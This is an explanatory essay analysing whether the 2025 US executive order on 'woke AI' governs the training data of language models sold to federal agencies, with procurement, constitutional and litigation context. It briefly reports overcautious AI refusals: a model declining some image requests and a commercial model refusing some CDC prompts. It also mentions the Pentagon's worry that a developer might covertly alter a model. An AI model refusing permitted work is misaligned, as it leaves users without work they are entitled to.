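# Whether the 2025 US "Woke AI" Executive Order Reaches Training Data

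## The order, its guidance and how a language model is made

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. The order limits which large language models (LLMs) federal agencies may buy. LLMs are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from very large amounts of text to answer prompts in natural language. Agencies may buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on race, sex and gender, and the order singles out the ideology of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI).

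The principles may apply to the text a model learns from or only to the answers it gives. Agencies must buy models "developed" in accordance with them, and choosing training data is a large part of developing a model. But the principles mostly describe how a model should respond to its users, and the rule against ideological judgments concerns judgments encoded in a model's "outputs". Leaving a group of websites out of the training data, for example, is part of development, but it may not change any answer the finished model gives. If the principles cover that choice, a company that sells to the government may have to defend not only its model's answers but also what it left out of a collection of trillions of words.

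### What the order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), binds agencies: executive departments, military departments, independent establishments of the executive branch and corporations that the government wholly owns. It places no direct duty on any AI company. Trump wrote in the purpose section that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models function in the private marketplace, but that it has an obligation to be careful about what it buys. A developer therefore has obligations only if it sells to the government, and its contract sets them. The order also gives no one a right to enforce it in court against the United States.

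Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy first and indicates uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that a model is nonpartisan and that its developers do not intentionally encode ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model may therefore write a speech in favor of a tax cut if a user asks for one.

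Trump cited three incidents in the order's purpose section to show why the principles are needed, but did not name the models. When users requested pictures of Vikings, the Pope or the Founding Fathers, one model drew these historical figures with a different race or sex. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for people of other races. A third told a user that one should not "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three incidents involve pictures, although the order's binding rules cover only LLMs, which it defines as models that generate natural-language responses. The order left other kinds of model to later guidance.

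That guidance was also supposed to make exceptions, as appropriate, for national security systems, a legal category that includes computer systems for intelligence and military operations. In his memorandum to agencies, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), exempted these systems entirely from the requirements, though he encouraged agencies to apply them where practicable (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

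Military buyers make a similar demand. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its plans for military AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum of January 9, 2026. *Tech leader*, a page from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes the passage in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth also ordered officials to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make them a primary criterion in procurement. A vendor whose model is used in an exempt system may therefore still have to show that the model is not slanted.

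### From the order to a contract

The order reaches companies through OMB guidance, agency procurement policies and contract terms. It gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to write guidance for agencies. Vought issued that guidance, memorandum M-26-04, three weeks after the deadline. Agencies then had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. Every new solicitation or order for an LLM must now include contract terms on the Unbiased AI Principles. Agencies should also add such terms to existing contracts where they can, at the latest before they use an option to extend one. They need not apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source license, though they should check those models before use. The memorandum also does not govern AI that a contractor uses for its own administrative purposes.

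The Department of Energy provides an example of the remaining steps. On May 8, 2026, about two months after the deadline, it sent its contracting officers an acquisition letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The letter implements Vought's memorandum and has the same title. Officers must put the clause attached to the letter into new contracts for AI services. The principles become a company's legal obligation only when it signs a contract containing that clause. If the company then fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment and eventually terminate the contract. Under the order, if an agency terminates a contract for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem, the vendor also pays for decommissioning the model.

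Agencies commonly buy LLMs through resellers, or through firms that build someone else's LLM into a larger product. The vendor that signs the contract is therefore often not the developer that trained the model and knows what went into it. Vought acknowledged that what an agency can learn through a third party depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Contracts deal with this through flowdown terms, which the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The Energy Department's clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier, but it does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories. The department postponed applying the clause to those contracts because applying the policy to research is complex.

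The main dates are these:

- **July 23, 2025.** Trump signs the order.
- **December 11, 2025.** Vought issues the OMB memorandum. It lapses on December 11, 2027, as Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology policy, records, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.
- **March 6, 2026.** The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies use, releases a first draft of its own clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft covers AI systems in general.
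- **March 11, 2026.** Agencies' deadline for updating their procurement policies.
- **June 17, 2026.** GSA publishes a second draft and invites comments until August 3 in GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This version is narrower, as the law firm Venable explains in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026): it applies where an LLM will process government data.
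- **October 19, 2026.** GSA's final clause takes effect.
- **October 20, 2026.** The Pentagon issues its own guidance on the principles to its acquisition leaders.

GSA's final clause is a class deviation, an authorized departure from an agency's procurement regulation that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking. That rulemaking is still to come, with another round of public comment. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the final text, which now calls for "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers. The clause's flowdown to subcontractors is also narrower than the Energy Department's, although both agencies started from the same order. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause passes to subcontractors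 that design, develop, deploy or operate an LLM processing government data, and it defines a subcontractor as a firm that itself handles such data.

The Pentagon issued templates with its memorandum on the White House directives. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, the official in charge of defense contracting policy, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the directives is mandatory. He attached three documents: a form on which the office that needs the AI selects the appropriate transparency requirements, standard language telling vendors what documentation to submit, and language for the contract itself. Military offices can adapt all three to the purchase and its level of risk, so anyone who wants to know what a given vendor has promised will have to read that vendor's contract.

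### Where a slant can enter a model

Whether these promises cover training data depends partly on what "development" involves. An LLM is built in several stages, and a political slant can enter at any of them. Suppose a user in a federal agency asks, "Should Congress raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour?" Part of the question is factual (how many jobs would disappear, how many workers would earn more) and part is a judgment about how to weigh the lost jobs against the higher pay, so both principles apply.

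A developer starts to shape a model's answer to the minimum-wage question when it collects a corpus, the body of text from which the model will learn. Most of this text typically comes from the public web, with books, computer code and other material added. Developers then remove duplicates and spam, block some sites, and often use an automated scorer to keep pages that resemble good writing and discard the rest. They also decide how heavily each source should count. This work is called data curation, which means choosing, filtering, weighting, rewriting or adding training data. It determines how many economics papers, union leaflets, newspaper editorials and complaints from restaurant owners remain in the corpus. A scorer that favors formal prose will probably keep the papers and discard many of the complaints, although nobody designed it with wages in mind.

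Pretraining comes next, and it is the largest stage by far. The developer breaks the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model practices predicting each token from the ones before it. For each prediction the model incurs a penalty:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is small when p is close to 1 and grows as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty. This moves the model's probabilities toward the proportions in its data.

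A toy case shows how curation feeds through. Say the corpus contains 100 passages beginning "A $15 minimum wage would", of which 70 go on to describe lost jobs and 30 go on to describe higher pay. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives those continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Now the developer decides to count one well-edited source twice, and all 30 of the higher-pay passages happen to come from it. The balance becomes 70 to 60, and the probability of the higher-pay continuation rises from 30% to about 46%. The developer made a decision about editing quality and got a change on wages. (A real model takes far more context into account than a five-word opening, so the effect of such a decision on an actual answer is much harder to predict.)

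A model that has only been pretrained is of little use to a federal employee because it just continues text. Given a question about the minimum wage, it might produce four more questions, as on an exam paper. Post-training makes the model answer. Developers train it on example conversations, then usually collect ratings of competing answers, from people or from other models, and adjust the weights toward the kind of answer that scores well. One answer might recommend raising the minimum wage, another might oppose it, and a third might set out the estimated gains and losses and leave the choice to the reader. Which one scores best depends on the developer's instructions to the raters, and on the raters' own leanings where the instructions don't cover the case. The examples and ratings are also training data, so a rule about "training data" could reach a few thousand carefully written answers,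 the whole pretraining corpus, or both. Checking a few thousand answers for political judgments is much easier than checking the corpus.

After training, the developer can still steer the model without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's prompt. It might tell the model to present the main arguments on disputed policies without offering an opinion, and it can be rewritten in a few hours. A reseller that cannot alter the training data can often write its own system prompt.

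Output filters, the last step, are separate programs that inspect an answer before the user sees it and can block or replace it. A filter might block everything that looks like campaign material, which would treat both sides of the wage debate alike. If it blocked an essay against the raise but allowed one in favor, the product would be slanted even though the underlying model had written both.

These causes are hard to distinguish by looking only at a model's output. The refusal in Trump's second example could come from ratings in post-training, a line in a system prompt or a filter. Trump attributed the altered historical figures to training, writing that the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements", but a hidden instruction added to each user's request could produce the same pictures with no change to the training. An agency that objects to an answer about the minimum wage would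 not know from the answer alone whether to complain about the training data or the system prompt.

There are three main ways to read the order's reach, and they treat the developer's double counting of a source differently. On the narrow reading, the principles govern only a model's outputs, so the double counting matters to an agency only if the model's answers are slanted. On the middle reading, the principles cover data choices that a developer makes in order to slant outputs, so the developer may count the source twice for its editing but not to promote a higher minimum wage. On the wide reading, the principles govern all of development, including all data curation, so the developer has to answer for the double counting whatever the motive was.

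## Whether the order's wording covers how a model is trained

No rule in Trump's order mentions training data. The dispute over the order's reach is about a few phrases in four sections, and those phrases differ in legal weight. Section 3 is the main binding provision, because it limits what agency heads may buy. Section 4 lists what OMB's guidance had to contain and which terms agencies must put in contracts. Section 2 defines terms, and section 1 explains why Trump issued the order. Section 1 can help a reader interpret section 3, but it can't add a duty that section 3 lacks.

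### The wide reading: all of development

The wide reading relies on the word "developed" in section 3, under which agencies may "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" the principles. Trump could have written "LLMs that comply with" them, and he used "comply" elsewhere in the order, so "developed" presumably adds something. Choosing training data is part of developing a model, so under this reading that choice would also have to accord with the principles.

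However, the principles are mostly about how a finished model behaves. Building something in accordance with a performance standard usually just means building it so that it meets the standard. An emissions limit, for example, restricts a car's exhaust but not the manufacturer's choice of steel. Section 4(b) strengthens this objection. It sets out the contract terms that will bind a vendor, and those terms must require that "the procured LLM comply with" the principles. The word "developed" is missing both there and in the instruction that agencies adopt procedures to ensure compliance. A defender of the wide reading can fairly reply that one of the principles addresses developers directly, so a model can't comply with it if its developer did not. But that argument extends the order only to the conduct that the principle forbids, which is much less than the whole of development.

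The most vivid language supporting the wide reading is in Section 1. Trump objected to ideological biases and social agendas "built into AI models", and he blamed the altered pictures of historical figures on how a model "was trained". In the Federal Register's text, his list of what DEI means "in the AI context" includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. "Incorporation" is the word in the order that best supports applying it to training data, because a model might incorporate a concept by learning from a few thousand sociology papers, even if it never recommends the concept to anyone.

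Taken that literally, though, the passage would defeat the order's other principle, truth-seeking, which requires "historical accuracy" and "scientific inquiry". A model trained on nothing about critical race theory could not explain it to a federal employee or help one argue against it. Section 1 also treats built-in bias as a problem because it can distort the quality and accuracy of "the output". In *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, the Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) describes section 1 as a nonbinding preamble and notes that DEI, its main target, appears only once more in the order and is not defined.

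Section 2 also defines an LLM as a model "trained on vast, diverse datasets" that enable it to answer prompts. This definition gives the wide reading little support, since it only determines which products the order covers. It shows that the drafters had datasets in mind, but that could as easily count against the wide reading, because they still wrote no standard for datasets.

Some lawyers who advise contractors do take "developed" seriously. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field*, a March 2026 commentary by the procurement lawyer Philip Lee, advises companies to check that their AI systems "are being developed and operate" in line with the principles. Lee warns that failure could make them ineligible for a contract or expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that cheat the government. Because clients risk these penalties if they guess wrong, a lawyer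 could give this advice without believing that the wide reading is correct. Lee's own paraphrase of section 3 is that a model qualifies when it is "developed to be" truth-seeking and neutral, which describes an aim for the finished model and sets no test for each thing used to build it.

A deeper problem is that no corpus is neutral. Rozenshtein, who made this argument earlier with the law professors James Grimmelmann and Blake Reid, points out that every choice in building a model embeds values, from the data to the feedback. Even the choice to keep or discard the restaurant owners' complaints about wages tilts the corpus. If the order required each such choice to be ideologically neutral in itself, no developer could comply and agencies could buy no LLMs. Trump plainly didn't intend that, because section 3 opens by declaring a policy of promoting the use of trustworthy AI. The wide reading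 would also give the word "intentionally" no effect. Its defenders could propose a weaker duty, such as taking reasonable care over the balance of a corpus, but the order contains no such wording.

### The narrow reading: answers only

Most of the order's verbs support the narrow reading, that it covers a model's outputs and not its training. The truth-seeking requirement applies to models "responding to user prompts", neutral models "do not manipulate responses", and developers must not encode judgments "into an LLM's outputs". An official could check nearly all of this by prompting a model and reading its responses.

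The narrow reading is weakest on the sentence about encoding. The model is the grammatical subject everywhere else in the principles, but here the subject is developers: "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs". The judgments appear in the outputs, but developers have to encode them earlier, while building or configuring the product. The ban therefore covers those earlier choices, even if compliance is tested by examining outputs.

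The truth-seeking principle places no separate duty on developers. Section 4(a)(i) also requires OMB to account for "technical limitations", which suggests that the drafters expected models to make some mistakes however carefully a company built them. If a model gave a wrong date because of a gap in its training data, the question would be whether the answer complied with the principle, with some allowance for what is feasible. The narrow reading fits this principle well, and most of the dispute concerns ideological neutrality.

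Its supporters can also point to the documents listed in section 4(a)(ii). OMB had to let vendors show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, "specifications" (descriptions of how the model should behave), "evaluations" (test results) "or other relevant documentation". The same provision discourages agencies, "where practicable", from requiring vendors to disclose model weights or "other sensitive technical data". The list does not mention the training corpus, though if the principles governed the corpus, one would expect some record of it to be among the first items listed.

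But the list is open-ended. Lawyers normally read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the items before it. A raw corpus of trillions of words bears little resemblance to a system prompt, but a two-page description of filtering rules is rather like a specification. The provision also covers only how a vendor may satisfy a transparency requirement, so it doesn't define everything a developer must refrain from doing.

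Section 4(a)(iii) adds that the guidance should "avoid over-prescription" and give vendors latitude to take different approaches. This counts heavily against the wide reading, which would subject every filtering decision to a government rule. It counts much less against the narrow reading, which bans only skewing data on purpose. Developers could still filter for quality, remove spam, weight sources and buy archives as they like, provided they weren't doing so to build a political judgment into the model.

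In section 1, Trump also expresses hesitation about regulating AI models sold to private customers. Developers usually train the models they sell to private customers and to agencies on the same corpus, so a rule about the corpus would affect both. But he expresses that hesitation in a sentence justifying a purchasing rule that was bound to put some pressure on sellers. His hesitation is a reason to resolve doubts in favor of the less intrusive reading, but it can't remove a restriction that section 3 clearly imposes.

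### The middle reading: data chosen in order to slant answers

The phrase "intentionally encode" specifies an aim but not a method. Suppose a developer wants its model to favor a $15 minimum wage. It could add a line to the system prompt, tell its raters to prefer answers that recommend the increase, or remove from the training corpus the economics papers that find large job losses. The developer makes the same judgment and seeks the same result in each case, so it would be strange if section 3 prohibited the first two methods but allowed the third, which an agency would have the most trouble detecting.

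Rozenshtein reads the phrase differently. He thinks "intentionally" suggests that the order is concerned with "top-down" alignment during post-training, rather than with values that emerge from massive pretraining data and may be inescapable. This is a sensible account of the usual case, but it already covers some training data, because the example conversations and ratings used in post-training are data too. His distinction is really between values that somebody imposed and values that nobody chose. It excuses the automated scorer that threw out the restaurant owners' complaints because of their grammar, but not the developer that deleted the papers on job losses to get a particular answer, since that decision was as top-down as any instruction to a rater. His reasoning therefore separates deliberate slanting from accidental slanting, and the stage of training matters only because deliberate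 slanting is more common in the later stages.

An opponent of the middle reading can still object that the order covers only what a developer encodes "into an LLM's outputs". Data choices affect outputs by changing probabilities. A developer that removes one newspaper from trillions of words may have a bad motive but change no answer, in which case it has encoded nothing. This objection seems right, and it means that a bad motive is not enough under the middle reading if the data choice has no way to affect the outputs. Deleting a whole body of research is different, because a model's answers on a narrow question may depend on it.

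The other objection is that applying the order to training data would be redundant. If skewed data lead to skewed answers, the agency can complain about the answers without mentioning the data. This is usually true, as the following cases show, but not always.

| Case | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quality scorer drops many complaints from employers; the model's answers on wages are balanced | Complies | Complies | The developer must justify the scorer |
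| The developer deletes papers on job losses to promote a raise; the answers favor a raise | Violation, because of the answers | Violation, because of the answers and the deletion | Violation |
| The developer makes the same deletion, but a reseller's system prompt produces balanced answers | Complies | Arguable violation | Violation |

The narrow and middle readings give different results in the reseller case. The phrase "developed in accordance with" favors the agency, because someone deliberately slanted the model while building it, but "into an LLM's outputs" favors the vendor, because the reseller's prompt keeps the judgment from reaching users. A federal employee who used the same model without that prompt would get the slanted answers.

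### Would a rule about data regulate speech outside the contract?

Some of these doubts might disappear if one reading were unconstitutional. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars it from using its spending to control speech it could not regulate directly. When a legal text has two plausible meanings, courts tend to prefer the one that avoids a serious constitutional problem. The order itself gives some support for that preference, since it directs agencies three times to act consistently with applicable law.

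The argument for reading the order narrowly then runs as follows:

1. A developer's choice of training data, or the answers that result from it, is protected speech.
2. One pretraining corpus usually serves every customer, so a federal condition on the corpus changes the answers that private customers receive.
3. The government may not use a purchase to control speech outside the contract.
4. Agencies should therefore read the order as leaving the corpus alone.

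The closest Supreme Court precedent for the opening premise is Moody v. NetChoice (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms remove or rank posts. The majority reasoned that a company that compiles and curates other people's speech into its own product is engaging in expression, and that a state may not interfere just to obtain a better ideological balance. Five groups applied this reasoning to LLMs in a brief supporting Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in its 2026 litigation with the Pentagon (FIRE, 2026). The groups, which included the free-speech organization FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, argued that Anthropic's choices about Claude's output are expressive and that the First Amendment protects them. Rozenshtein also thinks the First Amendment probably protects LLM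 outputs, either as the developer's speech or because users have a right to receive them.

Moody's reasoning about news feeds doesn't extend directly to a pretraining corpus. Users see a feed, and the selection is itself the product, but they don't see the corpus, and deleting duplicate pages from it expresses very little. Moody also concerned laws regulating private companies, not government purchases, and the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws were valid.

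The First Amendment is a reason to be wary of both the wide reading and the middle one. The more deliberate a selection is, the more it looks like editing, so a developer that builds a corpus to express a political outlook has a much better claim to be speaking than one whose spam filter happens to remove some political pages. Under the middle reading, the order forbids exactly that kind of deliberate choice. The wide reading would burden many more decisions, though most of them are hardly expressive. The order softens the problem by allowing judgments that users can readily see.

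Whether a developer must use one corpus for all its customers depends partly on cost. Adding a system prompt for federal users is cheap. Rozenshtein considers it feasible, though "still not trivial", for a developer to fine-tune one base model differently for different customers. Pretraining a second base model on a different corpus would mean repeating the largest stage of training. A vendor can therefore afford to keep its commercial product unchanged under a rule about answers, but perhaps not under a rule about pretraining data.

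Developers can and do make government versions of their models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon had used "Claude Gov", Anthropic's set of dedicated models for national security users, since March 2025. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial model in 2025, and that model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. Civilian agencies may well buy the same models as other customers. A dedicated version can also start from the same pretrained model as the commercial one, in which case a condition on the corpus would still affect both.

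The precedents support different conclusions on the premise about speech outside the contract. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Court upheld rules that stopped federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients on abortion. It reasoned that the government could decide what its own program was for, and it relied on the fact that clinics could still speak about abortion in separate programs they paid for themselves. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. An organization can't hold an official belief only while it is spending federal funds, so the condition also governed what it said with its own money.

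Rozenshtein places the executive order "squarely" under Rust. He reads its principles as product specifications that apply to the models the government buys and leave the rest of the vendor's business alone. This is persuasive for a rule about a model's answers. If an agency can require a contractor's vaccine pamphlet to be accurate, it can require the same of a chatbot. For a rule about training data, the comparison with Rust depends on whether the developer can realistically keep a separate product, as the clinics had separate programs. If it can't, the case begins to resemble Alliance for Open Society.

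A data requirement would still differ from the aid groups' case, because they had to profess a belief and a data requirement wouldn't require anyone to do that. The effect on private customers would come from the developer's decision to save money by training one model. Sellers often redesign a whole product line to suit one large buyer, and people don't ordinarily say that the buyer has regulated the other customers. Software that converses with millions of people about politics may deserve more protection than a truck, but none of these precedents settles whether the cost of maintaining a second model turns a purchasing specification into a condition on outside speech.

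Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996) held that the First Amendment can protect an independent contractor from government retaliation for speech. County commissioners in Kansas had ended a trash hauler's contract after he criticized them. Judges weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interests as a buyer. An agency that invented a complaint about a developer's training data because it disliked an executive's newspaper interviews would be open to a retaliation claim under Umbehr. A developer that simply objects to a data requirement has a weaker argument under the case, because the hauler's opinions had no bearing on how he collected trash, whereas the training data is part of what the agency is paying for.

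Other commentators are less comfortable with the order than Rozenshtein. *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* reports that Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told *The New York Times* that the lack of clarity about what makes a model biased could be a problem. It also reports that Senator Edward Markey urged companies to fight the order and called it part of an effort to eliminate dissent. *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order* quotes a critic who suspected that the order was designed to discriminate against one viewpoint, and reports the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury's fear that companies would rework their training data to follow the party line. Lakier's and Chowdhury's worries reinforce each other, because a developer that can't tell which data choices an agency will call biased has a reason to alter more of its corpus than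 the order requires. Its private customers would get the altered model too.

Rozenshtein's defense of the order also depends on how one reads it. He answers the objection about shared models by arguing that the order is aimed at post-training, which a developer can vary by customer, and that vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosure. If the order is read to cover the whole training corpus, he loses the first argument and his defense rests on disclosure alone. A scholar can thus consistently find the order constitutional and the broad reading of it doubtful. The First Amendment probably gives agencies a good reason not to stretch "developed" to cover ordinary data curation, but a much weaker reason to ignore the plain ban on intentional encoding.

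### What the 2026 Anthropic rulings decided

Two courts ruled in 2026 on a closely related dispute, but neither decided these questions. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 27, 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems, and that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon acted under two procurement statutes, so the case went to two courts.

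In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March (posted in full as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) and on August 27 gave Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and violated the statute behind the designation. She relied partly on the Pentagon's own memorandum, which explained the supposed risk by citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By contrast, no one had treated the usage restrictions as a danger in the two years they had been in force.

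Lin also found that the Umbehr balancing test didn't apply, because the government had gone beyond ending a contract. It had permanently barred Anthropic from all federal work and ordered other companies to boycott it, which she treated as an exercise of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would win under the test anyway. But she accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and she did not reach Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination, which are the claims a vendor would most naturally bring against a rule about ideological data.

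The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon still included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the statute did not authorize the action, so she did not address the constitutional question.

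*Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) had observed in April that Anthropic's claim depended on its being punished for publicly expressing its positions "and sticking to" them. In the two courts, Lin thought the government punished Anthropic for expressing its positions, while Katsas thought it punished the company for sticking to them. In March, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had raised a similar doubt about whether a dispute over terms of use is about speech at all.

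If a developer lost a contract after refusing to promise anything about its corpus, an agency defending a data requirement would quote Katsas and call the dispute contractual, as he called Anthropic's. The analogy is imperfect. The Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude in its own operations, and Katsas was deciding why it had excluded a supplier, not whether a contract term may reshape a product sold to the public. Both courts found protected speech in Anthropic's public advocacy, and Lin also counted what the company told the Pentagon directly about its limits. Neither court needed to hold that choosing training data is speech, and neither ruled on Executive Order 14319.

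Lin did address slant built in before delivery, in answering the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments", which is close to what the order calls encoding. She said that the military tests each new Claude model before deployment, including on the scenarios it has in mind, and that the government had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a hidden change. She also listed as undisputed that models can reflect skewed judgments "embedded in their training data". So she accepted that training data can carry a slant, but on that record she was content for the government to look for problems in the model's behavior. This mildly supports the narrow reading as a matter of policy, but she did not rule on what section 3 means.

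Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The September decision stands in the meantime, but it doesn't cancel Lin's ruling, which concerns a designation under a different statute.

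### Which reading fits best

No court has ruled on the order, so its interpretation depends mainly on the text. For ideological neutrality, the text best supports the middle reading, which gives effect to each of the words "developed", "intentionally", "encode" and "outputs". It is hard to explain under the narrow reading why section 3 addresses developers at all, or under the wide reading why it addresses only what they do intentionally. The narrow reading fits truth-seeking better, because that principle has no rule about developers' conduct.

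The case against the wide reading is fairly firm, because too many parts of the order conflict with it and applying it strictly would make compliance impossible. The case for preferring the middle reading to the narrow one is weaker. An agency lawyer could reasonably hold that "into an LLM's outputs" limits the whole sentence to answers, and a judge worried about shared corpora might agree, at least for pretraining. Later official documents may change how far the order reaches in practice. OMB's December 2025 guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), requires vendors to supply information on how their models are built and trained but prohibits no particular model. An agency can ask about training without claiming that section 3 sets a standard for the data.

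## Which choices about data would encode an ideological judgment

The order's ban on encoding applies only if a developer intentionally encodes a partisan or ideological judgment into a model's outputs, and the user neither prompted that judgment nor can readily find it. A data choice that fails any of these conditions falls outside the ban, even under the middle reading, which extends the ban to data chosen to slant answers. Removing duplicate pages, for example, falls outside it because nobody made a political judgment. The order defines none of these terms, and Vought's memorandum to agencies repeats them without explanation.

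The ban on encoding ideological judgments is the second sentence of the neutrality principle. The first sentence requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses" in favor of ideological dogmas. That sentence doesn't mention intent and has no exception, so an agency could invoke it against a slant that nobody planned. However, "manipulate" usually implies intent, and a vendor would argue that it doesn't cover an unplanned slant.

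### What makes a judgment ideological

A judgment is a conclusion somebody has reached, often about what is good or how much something matters. "A $15 minimum wage is worth some lost jobs" is a judgment. If 70 of 100 passages in a corpus mention lost jobs, that is only a proportion, and it can arise without anyone having a view on wages.

"Ideological" is much harder to define than "partisan," which normally means favoring a party or its candidates. Trump came closest to defining it in section 1 of the order, where he listed the concepts he associates with DEI. The list, as published in the Federal Register, includes both critical race theory, which is a body of scholarship, and unconscious bias, which is partly a claim about psychology that researchers can test. If a testable claim can be ideological, a model could violate neutrality by reporting an experiment. Vought dropped the words "such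 as DEI" when he restated the principle, which makes his version more even-handed but gives vendors less idea of what he has in mind.

The dictionary definition of "ideological" doesn't help much in interpreting "ideological judgment." National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), from a group of civil rights organizations, cites a definition of the word as based on a particular set of ideas or beliefs, and points out that this would cover free speech, due process and equality before the law, along with Trump's own "America First" platform. No agency is likely to reject a chatbot for favoring free speech, so the word must mean something narrower, but the order doesn't indicate how much narrower. When GSA released its first draft clause, the law firm Venable also asked how the agency would define "ideological judgments" (*GSA Proposes New Contract Clause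 Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Harper reports that the Pentagon's October memorandum suggests that contracting language should define key terms. That could produce a different definition in each contract.

Under one workable definition, a judgment is ideological if it takes a side on a question that divides political camps and that evidence alone can't settle. A position on whether to raise the minimum wage fits this definition better than an estimate of how many jobs the increase would eliminate, which evidence could in principle settle.

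Someone still has to decide which questions evidence can settle. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), a paper on how generative AI handles social identity, argues that the criteria for both "political bias" and "truthfulness" are inherently contestable. It concludes that the order makes federal contracting a way to discipline developers whose models promote progressive goals. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second doesn't follow from it alone, because vague terms give officials discretion that a later administration could use against the other side.

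### Slanted compared with what?

A developer encodes a judgment into outputs by building a model whose answers reflect it. According to Venable, GSA's June 2026 draft listed "training data selection" among the methods of embedding a judgment, along with fine-tuning and system prompts. But anyone who claims that a data choice slanted the answers must be able to describe unslanted ones, and Trump provided no such baseline.

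Suppose an agency asks a model 100 times, in varied wording, what a $15 minimum wage would do, and 50 of the answers stress lost jobs. A simple measure of slant is:

slant = share of answers stressing lost jobs − share in the baseline

The result depends on the baseline, as these invented numbers show:

| Baseline | Share stressing lost jobs | Slant of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages on the subject | 60% | −10 points |
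| Equal treatment of the two sides | 50% | 0 |
| Economists who answered a survey | 40% | +10 points |

The model understates job losses by the first standard and exaggerates them by the last. If its developer had given academic economics extra weight, that choice would have moved the model's answers away from one baseline and toward another. Critics could then cite accurate figures to accuse the developer of slanting the model, and defenders could cite accurate figures to argue that the developer had corrected a slant.

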